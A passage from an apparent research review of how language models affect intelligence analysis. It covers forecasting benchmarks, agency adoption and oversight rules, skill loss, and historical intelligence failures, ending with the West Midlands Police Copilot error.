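A model can follow every step of a structured technique. *Before the Action* (July 2026) gives models written procedures for ACH, assumptions checks, what-if analysis and other techniques, and has them generate hypotheses. A judge then compares two sets of hypotheses presented in arbitrary order. This tests hypothesis generation, the part of ACH that the experiment with British analysts left out by supplying all four hypotheses. But a judge may prefer a set that does not contain the true explanation.

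Using a model to fill in the matrix might remove some of the inconsistency that analysts showed in that experiment, but the scoring rule would still let several weak items outweigh a strong one. An agency that trusted a model to estimate how well each item fits each hypothesis could have a computer apply Bayes' rule to those estimates instead of using the count.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) tested how models judge source reliability by comparing their ratings of news sites with those of two organisations that assess such sites, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the 977 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models classified over 90% of the low-credibility sites as unreliable and over 90% of the high-credibility sites as reliable. The models' errors relative to NewsGuard's ratings varied with a site's political orientation. The research dates from February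 2025, so the models it tested are nearly two years old.

A model's agreement with raters on well-known websites is weak evidence that it could judge the people behind an intelligence report, because it can absorb a news site's public reputation in training. A source's friend in the president's office has no such reputation, so the analyst must judge that person's access and motives from a few lines of reporting.

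A model can also drop uncertainty when it summarises someone else's judgment. If a report says the army will "probably" go home and the summary says it will go home, the summary has changed the assessment without inventing a fact. The low marks that Gemini and Copilot received for expressing uncertainty make this a reasonable worry, but a grade for a whole paper does not measure how often it happens. An agency could measure this easily by giving a model reports with known likelihood terms and counting how many of them the summaries keep.

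There is even less evidence on whether models give stable answers. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs. It asks, as a research question, how to verify that a model complies with Directive 203 when this happens, but reports no test. At the War College, Claude gave two panels nearly identical answers to the same question. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, models connected two people with similar names when given only those two, but failed to connect them when the researchers added two more people.

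Asking a model the border question in several ways could reveal inconsistent estimates. For example, the model might give the minister a 25% chance that the army will invade but, when she rewords the question, a 60% chance that the army will stay on its own side of the border. These answers are incompatible because the second implies a 40% chance of invasion. Consistent answers would be less informative, because a model that has accepted a planted report may repeat the same mistake however the analyst words the question.

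### Forecasting against experts

Live forecasting tests measure accuracy directly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals'. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

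| Tournament | AI team's score | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as these professionals. In the spring tournament, Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the gap at −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest advantage. The choice of system still matters a great deal. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

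ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a similar result in July 2026. Its leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares improving machines with forecasts that people made in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for this time gap, but acknowledges that the adjustment is becoming less reliable. The Metaculus result does not have this weakness, because the professionals and the machines forecast during the same season.

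A more important objection for intelligence work is that a system may score well on ForecastBench's market questions largely by staying close to the market price. These questions, taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, account for about half of a system's score, and forecasters receive the current price with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. Intelligence analysts have no such price for questions like what a president has privately decided.

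The questions benchmarks have scored so far are also the easier ones to score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that they lean towards short horizons. Ministers often need conditional forecasts as well, such as whether an opposing army would attack if they reinforced the border. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought the models were behind top superforecasters. He adds that leading forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which suggests that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to developments with few precedents, such as some surprise attacks.

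The leading systems are more elaborate than simple chatbots. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, so an analyst using one would probably get a somewhat weaker forecast.

### What rising accuracy does to human review

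The forecasting results raise a practical concern that a reviewer who overrules the tool may lower accuracy on questions with public evidence and a closing date. An analyst who disagrees with a leading system about whether an army will cross a border within sixty days now needs a specific reason, such as an intercept the system never received. A general feeling that the probability is too low is enough only if her scored record shows that such feelings are usually right.

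This argument does not necessarily apply to judgments about hidden intentions, or to cases in which an adversary feeds the system false reports. Nobody has measured the models' accuracy in these cases, and high scores on other tasks could make reviewers less watchful in them.

Reviewers can also help even if they forecast no better than the model. A reviewer who opens the original intercept can find out whether the colonel said that the high command had cancelled all leave, and whether three reports in the draft all come from that one call. The tests of Gemini and Copilot suggest that reviewers would find the most to correct in the sourcing, at least in the versions that Borek and Marcotte graded.

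## What agencies have deployed, what the rules require and what analysts report

Intelligence agencies have started using language models, but no one has published an experiment on how the models affect working analysts' accuracy. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Most public information about these tools comes from speeches like Ellis's and from the trade press. It is much more informative about what agencies have bought or plan to buy than about how the tools have changed assessments.

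### What the CIA and other agencies have announced

The first AI-generated report already exists, but the AI "coworkers" that Ellis described are planned for the coming years. He said they would not do the analysts' thinking, although they are meant to help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Those officers would probably read much less of the underlying reporting themselves.

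Both of Ellis's disclosures are hard to interpret. The 300 projects may include trials and office software as well as tools that analysts use every day. Government Executive does not report how much of the first AI-generated report a person rewrote, or whether the report was a finished assessment or a write-up of newly collected information.

GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* describes a CIA chatbot, reportedly two years in development, that lets analysts talk with simulated presidents and prime ministers. In the border case, the analyst could ask the simulated president what concession would satisfy him. The answer might suggest a hypothesis she had missed, but it would not be evidence of what the real president wants. The CIA could test the chatbot by comparing what simulated leaders say they will do with what the real ones then do. Its chief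 technology officer publicly praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed the chatbot.

The CIA has added a fourth part to its AI strategy, which supports core missions such as objective analysis, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also changing to adopt AI quickly.

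In 2024, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that AI was not new to GCHQ or to the people who write assessments. They warned that without AI, analysts risked "drowning in data" and missing new threats. Their statement is the foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares the committee's assessments. The study does not discuss how far assessment staff had adopted AI, because it is unclassified.

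### The argument for moving fast

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, defended rapid adoption of new technology in a speech on 30 June 2026. He argued that no approach is risk-free and that the agency should take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He said that buying a new tool used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and made nearly 400 in one six-month period.

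He has a point about delay, because language models improve so quickly that a three-year wait would leave analysts with tools much weaker than those the public can use. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. He warns that unless the intelligence community changes its methods, it could become obsolete before it notices.

An agency can correct course only if it notices its mistakes, which is much harder in some kinds of intelligence work than in others. Ratcliffe's examples of success include locating Venezuela's president and finding an American airman shot down over Iran. He credits technology with helping to find the airman but does not specifically mention AI. The agency learns within hours or days whether it was right in such operations. But an analyst who misjudges a president's intentions may never find out, so the agency could keep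 using a tool that misleads her. Ratcliffe says that good intelligence will always require human judgment, but he does not explain how the CIA would tell whether its tools were improving that judgment.

No agency appears to have published accuracy figures for the AI tools its analysts use. Officials give figures for the number of projects, the speed of purchases and the volume of reporting. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 study from the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year, but the effect on accuracy would depend on whether the analyst spent those days checking sources or writing more papers. Agencies may hold classified test results, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether the risks agencies took were smart.

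Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and was looking to buy from several vendors. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the White House had ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Using several suppliers protects an agency from suddenly losing its tools. But an analyst who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn the new model's weaknesses when the agency replaces it.

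### American rules on AI in analysis

The main American rules on using AI in analysis are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump set a new national-security policy on AI in June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Congress added some duties in the defence act it passed in December 2025, and the Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would add more.

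| | What analysts must do | What readers must be able to learn | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, Directive 505 | Remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI | That AI produced or substantially influenced the data, with exceptions | Each agency, through its own audits and chief AI officer |
| White House, June 2026 memorandum | Train in using AI and understanding its limits | No specific requirement | Agency heads, with White House officials reviewing test methods |
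| U.S. Congress, fiscal 2026 act | Train yearly in Directive 203 | No new requirement | Agency heads, who must track how well their AI performs |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, fiscal 2027 bill | Meet the standards of Directive 203 as a matter of law | Which targeting outputs came from AI, with a review of other labels | Congress, through advance reports on novel uses |

Directive 505 requires that analysts be able to review, challenge and reject an AI system's findings. That right is of little use if the analyst cannot see where a finding came from. The directive also requires agencies to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable and, where relevant, to design tools that let analysts meet Directive 203 and the separate rules on sourcing.

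The disclosure rule leaves agencies discretion over when to label work that involved AI. ODNI suggests a watermark for material that AI "produced or substantially influenced", but does not define substantial influence. A paragraph written by a model would clearly qualify, but a paper written by a person might not, even if a search tool had left every report about the trade talks out of the analyst's results. Agencies can also omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security, so a minister could not take a missing label as proof that people did all the work.

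Most of Directive 505 also does not cover free, unmodified AI tools that an analyst uses on the same terms as the public. A standard that ODNI issued in December 2024 fills part of this gap. It sets out how to cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network, and MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* adds that it covers generative AI tools. Readers can use a citation to see where a fact came from, but they may not learn from it that a chatbot suggested the hypothesis the fact supports.

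ODNI leaves agencies to do most of the checking of their own AI. Each must audit its AI periodically, test for unexpected changes in performance, register its models in a shared inventory and tell users how to report problems. Continued testing makes sense, since Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91% of cases. An agency's own staff review its audits, and ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer reports on AI oversight at least once a year to the Director of National Intelligence, not to an outside body.

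### What the 2026 memorandum left unsettled

Directive 505 takes its minimum risk-management practices from a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 and its accompanying framework. Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The policy that replaced it does not mention Directive 505. The duties to stay accountable and to inform readers do not depend on Biden's policy, so they may still apply, but it is unclear which risk-management practices agencies must now follow.

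The White House gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy governing AI in national security systems. Agencies must then update their own rules to match. It also gave defence and intelligence leaders until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. The government does not appear to have published either document. It may never release all the testing methods, because the memorandum allows classified versions.

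The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up adoption. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available without delay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's support for constitutional rights and privacy is only nominal. That criticism concerns civil liberties more than the accuracy of assessments. On accuracy, the memorandum calls for reliable, robust AI and rigorous testing. Whether it weakens the safeguards on analysis depends largely on the policies that agencies write under it.

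### What Congress asks agencies to measure

In the fiscal 2026 act, the U.S. Congress required every agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, including its efficacy and trustworthiness. This is the clearest legal duty to measure whether the tools work, although the provision does not require agencies to publish the results. Congress also ordered testing standards for common uses of AI, citing machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples. People can check the output of all three, unlike a draft judgment on a president's intentions.

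The act's surveys of analytic objectivity may not fill the gap, because Congress did not require a question about AI. Five organisations, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must run their own surveys at least yearly for two years. They must ask staff about perceived bias or politicisation, including which products are most prone to it and whether people reported their concerns.

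The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill would require the intelligence community's chief AI officer to review the policies for labelling intelligence that AI has generated or modified. The Director of National Intelligence would have to issue guidance on AI agents and tell Congress about novel uses of AI before agencies deployed them. Legislators could then ask for test results while plans were still easy to change. Another section would abolish the position of community chief data officer. Directive 505 makes that officer responsible for setting standards on documenting AI training data, so ODNI would have to assign that job to someone else.

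The bill that the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed on 20 July would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new authorities, according to Federal News Network. Directive 505 already provides for the chief AI officer. An inspector general can readily check whether an agency followed a procedure, as the Defense Department's did when it found analysts who had received no training in Directive 203. To find out whether a tool made assessments less accurate, an inspector general would need records of outcomes and of what analysts thought before they used the tool.

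### British standards and the bodies that check them

British assessment standards also grew out of the failure over Iraq's weapons. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgments had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence. The government then created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets common standards for analysts across departments. The standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Analysts express likelihood with a standard scale called the Probability Yardstick and describe the strength of their evidence with a separate confidence rating.

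Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach the standard of comprehensiveness if the tools demonstrably find things that analysts would otherwise miss. That condition matters because, they warn, a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material.

In 2024 Britain had detailed policies on AI within its intelligence agencies, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems. It also had no common rule on when to tell a minister that AI had contributed to an assessment. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issue guidance on this, and thought that analysts should remain responsible for taking a tool's error rates into account.

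They also proposed a way to simplify those error rates for readers. The analyst would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help determine both the likelihood term and the confidence rating in the finished paper. A single rating would be easier for a busy minister to read, but it could hide why the model might be wrong. A classifier with an excellent record would score highly even if the neighbouring army had just learned to disguise its launchers. Using the rating twice could also lead an analyst to count the same weakness against both likelihood and confidence.

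Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews whether agencies use intrusive powers, such as intercepting communications, lawfully. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' policies, spending and operations, and its remit extends to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Neither of these independent bodies exists to score assessments routinely, though the committee could investigate a bad one afterwards. An AI system could comply with data-collection law and still mislead the analyst who reads its output.

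### What British analysts and officials said

Turing Institute researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups between June 2023 and January 2024. Participants said time pressure often forced analysts to use only the sources that looked most relevant. They wanted AI to sort and summarise more material, challenge draft assessments and estimate how accurate past key judgments had been. But one interviewee said a tool that quickly returned a convenient, expected answer might leave analysts less inclined to look at alternatives.

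Participants generally thought that a finished paper seldom needed to say more than that AI had been used, but people who read assessments wanted to know more. One participant warned that describing a tool in detail might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight, and another said that a report had failed if it took skill to interpret.

The researchers gave 16 senior officials a simulated crisis over election security, with invented output from an AI classifier. The officials examined this output more closely than is usual for other intelligence, and all were uncomfortable relying on a model whose reasoning they could not follow. They trusted AI more to detect events than to explain causes. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action on it alone. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one without it did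 not feel confident enough to make any decision.

This caution could be either appropriate reliance or algorithm aversion. The classifier was fictional, so the officials' response could not be judged against its real accuracy. The researchers also had no comparison group that received the same intelligence without any mention of AI, so they could not measure the label's effect. They acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know they are being watched, and senior officials have good reason to look careful in front of colleagues.

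The findings are more useful for predicting how readers might respond to a label. If ministers discount anything marked as AI-assisted, analysts will have a reason to interpret "substantially influenced" narrowly. Hughes and colleagues expect decision-makers to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI. Familiarity alone would not justify asking for less, because a minister can get used to a tool without learning how often it is wrong.

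Interviews and surveys can show where tools save time, what users refuse to do with them and which problems users notice. They are much weaker evidence about errors that users miss, as with the students who could not tell that a chatbot was endorsing their mistakes.

### Evidence on reduced effort and lost skill

The same problem affects research on whether AI makes professionals think less. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft published a survey of 319 office workers in various fields who used generative AI at least weekly and described 936 examples of using it. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. Participants also said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from writing answers to fitting the AI's answers into their work.

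Less effort does not necessarily make analysis worse, since an analyst who lets a tool format her source list may think harder about the sources. The survey measured how much thinking people believed they did, not the quality of their work. It also could not show that confidence in AI caused people to report less thinking, because they may trust AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought. The pattern would still worry an agency if it also held for key judgments, where an analyst confident in AI might stop checking a fluent draft.

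Measuring lost skill requires watching people work without the aid. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

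The decline is large enough to matter to patients and probably not due to chance alone. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it. The study also did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether the decline would last.

An image interpreter who searches satellite photographs for launchers does a fairly similar task, and an agency could repeat the comparison by occasionally turning off her classifier and giving her images with known contents. An all-source analyst would be harder to test because the agency has few known answers to score her against.

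## Case reports of intelligence failures

Agencies seldom learn whether an assessment was right, but after a disaster a government may open its files, question the people involved and publish an account of what went wrong. These inquiries are the most detailed public evidence of how working analysts reached particular conclusions. They can show a mechanism, such as how one unreliable source came to look like several, but not how often it operates, because governments rarely investigate assessments that turned out well.

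Investigators who examine only failures cannot calculate how often assessments fail with or without an AI tool. Suppose an agency writes 1,000 assessments in a year, 800 of them with the tool, and ten go badly wrong, including seven written with it. The failure rate is 0.9% with the tool and 1.5% without it, although a review of only the ten failures would make the tool look dangerous. Even these rates would not show that the tool helped, since analysts may have used it on easier questions.

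Investigators also know how events turned out, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence tried to limit this problem in the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) by disregarding post-war discoveries until they had analysed the pre-war material. The report warns that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be completely right. A fault that an inquiry finds in a failed assessment may therefore be just as common in successful ones.

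### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, US agencies issued the estimate that eventually led to Directive 203. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report, that all of this was wrong. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, and no significant stocks of the other weapons.

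The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, whose government had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. Analysts had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they thought it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that its programme was far more advanced than they had believed. Over the next decade a reasonable suspicion became a presumption that Iraq had the weapons, and analysts began to look for proof that it did not. They had little recent reporting to test this presumption. A later review on the CIA's website found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998, when UN inspectors left the country.

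The presumption affected how analysts interpreted Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that they were for centrifuges. But analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in a centrifuge, which they could. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said the same thing whether it was true or false, so the statement should have left the analysts' estimate roughly unchanged. They instead counted it as evidence for their theory, and once they interpreted denials this way, almost nothing could count as evidence against it.

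Nearly all the reporting on mobile biological factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defense Department officers failed to vet him, and CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. The department circulated almost a hundred reports based on his claims. The commission noticed a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, where repeated items on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

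This is another example of correlation neglect, and its effect grows with each repeated report. If one report raised a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%, treating four reports from the same man as independent would raise it to nearly 99%.

The Senate committee found a related fault that it called layering. Its overall conclusions, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, describe a few important cases in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. In the border case, analysts might estimate in one paper that there is an 80% chance the army is only exercising, in a second that an exercising army has an 80% chance of going home this month, and in a third that there is an 80% chance of a trade deal if it goes home. If each paper treats the previous conclusion as fact, the minister reads that a deal is 80% likely, when the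 chance of all three outcomes is only about 51%.

Several people could have stopped these errors. After the estimate appeared, serious doubts about Curveball became known inside the intelligence community, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove doubtful material from his United Nations speech. The speech and the estimate also used claims from a second source whom officials had already identified as a fabricator. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling discredited reports, so that source's report stayed in circulation. A modern search tool would presumably also retrieve such a report unless someone had marked it as false.

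The commission blamed poor collection and poor tradecraft, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. The finding about pressure relied partly on analysts' own statements, and people may not know or admit that pressure affected them.

Neither inquiry could show that a decision aid would have prevented the failure. An ACH matrix would have put the rocket explanation for the tubes next to the centrifuge one, which might have helped. But an analyst who entered Curveball's reports on separate rows would have counted the same lies many times. Better papers alone would not have made the conclusions right either. The commission complained partly that the agencies failed to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was, and an estimate that disclosed this might still have said that Iraq probably had some of the weapons.

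### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups attacked from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people in Israel and taking about 250 hostages. In February 2025 Israel's military published summaries of its own investigations, reporting that it had believed for years that Hamas did not want a major war and preferred economic improvements in Gaza. It had also believed that Hamas could cross the border at about eight points at most, but the attackers used more than 60 routes.

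As in Iraq, the fixed belief persisted despite contrary evidence. Military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan, known as Jericho Wall, for a mass assault, but officers regarded it as aspirational and beyond Hamas's abilities. The night before the attack, they noticed unusual signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but found innocent explanations and did not put the border forces on full alert.

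The investigators also criticised the army for depending on the border barrier, whose cameras, sensors and remotely controlled guns had allowed commanders to keep few soldiers nearby. Attackers disabled much of this equipment early on. Commanders had also counted on their intelligence systems to warn them of any large attack.

That expectation leads officers to treat silence from the sensors as evidence that no attack is coming. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 5% and believes the sensors would detect 90% of preparations for one, with no false alarms. If they detect nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they would actually detect only 40% of preparations, the chance should fall only to about 3%. An analyst who relies on a tool to flag dangerous reports faces the same calculation, and she can get it right only if she knows how much the tool misses. In Israel's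 case, silence was only part of the problem, because officers saw some of the signs and explained them away.

The military investigated itself, and in November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the investigations inadequate. The published findings attribute the failure more to beliefs about Hamas than to any particular technology. They support a warning about trusted sensors but are not evidence that an AI tool misled analysts.

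### Two air-defence failures

Distrusting or misreading a system can be as deadly as trusting it too much. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Official investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards them.

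One operator had also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he may have picked it up from another aircraft at the airport, because he had left his equipment set to the airport's range as the airliner flew on. After hearing "F-14", some of the crew apparently fitted later information to it without realising. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment" and suggested that stress and fixation on the task had contributed.

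The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The system had the right data but did not make it easy to use. The inquiry also had weaknesses. The American military was investigating its own ship, and Admiral William Crowe, who had endorsed the findings, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. That omission weakens the inquiry's account of the captain's conduct more than its account of the altitude, which was recorded on tape.

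On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the rules for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also operating without its usual link to other units, which could have given the crew a wider view of the airspace.

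The crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target. Their training had covered generic threats but included little on the threats Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

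The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only the low error rate would have trusted each alarm far too much.

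The Vincennes crew needed to give more weight to the altitude their system had recorded, while the Patriot crew needed to give less weight to the label theirs displayed, so a general rule drawn from either case would have made the other worse. Both cases are more relevant to classifiers than to all-source analysis. Like the cockpit experiments, they suggest that people may not consult a second source even when one is available.

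### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

The clearest officially documented case of a language model's error entering an intelligence product comes from a British police force, not a national agency. In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police assessed the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, a council-run body that advises on events at sports grounds, said Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The decision caused a national row, and the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October. The police supplied a written report for that meeting.

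In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the report. His letter of 14 January 2026 to the home secretary, written when he was chief inspector of constabulary, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and he described his views as preliminary.

| What the police report claimed | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK in November 2023, against West Ham | No such match took place |
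| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024 | Dutch police said 1,200, and that the figure of 5,000 concerned a match in Paris |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans deliberately targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
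| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentioned a single assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke connected only the first of these errors to AI. An interviewee told his inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant based on a language model, and called it a hallucination. Most of the other errors make Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous than the evidence supported, while the sentence Cooke quotes about West Ham states only that a match took place. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the content of the police assessments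 and how forcefully officers presented them.

He also found that some of the material in the report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had not helped prepare it. The force therefore did not properly validate everything it relied on. Bypassing intelligence staff does not fully explain the error, however, because the false match came from an intelligence specialist. Guildford (2026), a letter to Parliament from the force's chief constable, identifies the person who ran the Copilot search as the force's intelligence manager.

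The letter also shows that the match entered police planning much earlier than the written report suggests. In British police operations, the gold commander sets the strategy and the silver commander plans how to carry it out.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager runs the Copilot search and emails the result to the silver commander |
| 17 September | The manager includes the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
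| 1 October | An officer discusses the Amsterdam disorder with Dutch police |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the advisory group's chair a letter with false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group advises excluding away fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again with the written report, which includes the West Ham match |

### Did the AI error cause the ban?

Some accounts say that Copilot's error led to the decision to exclude the fans. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* attributes the decision to the error, though the article says only that Copilot partly informed it. The OECD incident database entry *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* states that Copilot's false information led to the ban. The entry's text is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

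It is hard to argue that the reference to the West Ham match led to the advisory group's first decision to exclude the fans, because the report containing it reached the group eight days after that decision. Cooke watched recordings of the earlier police briefings and found that the 16 October briefing did not include the new errors that appeared in the later report.

The dates alone do not show whether the invented match influenced the decision, however, because the commanders had known about it since September. They still went on planning for Maccabi's supporters to attend, and changed their position only after the conversation with Dutch police on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports on Amsterdam. The match therefore probably had little effect on the decision.

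Other material from Copilot may have influenced the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report published in February, went further than Cooke. The committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the key police claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. Some of this material was in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the first decision. The committee also accepted that the police view of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for excluding the fans.

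This makes it plausible that AI contributed, but how much is unknown. The committee did not publish the Copilot output or say exactly which claims came from it. Some of the errors clearly came from people. The chief constable admitted that the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a "professional assumption". Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had said on 1 October because the officer who took notes threw them away. Dutch police confirmed one influential remark, that they would never want Maccabi in Amsterdam again, but told the committee that they were referring to the clashes between fans and locals, not just the fans' behaviour.

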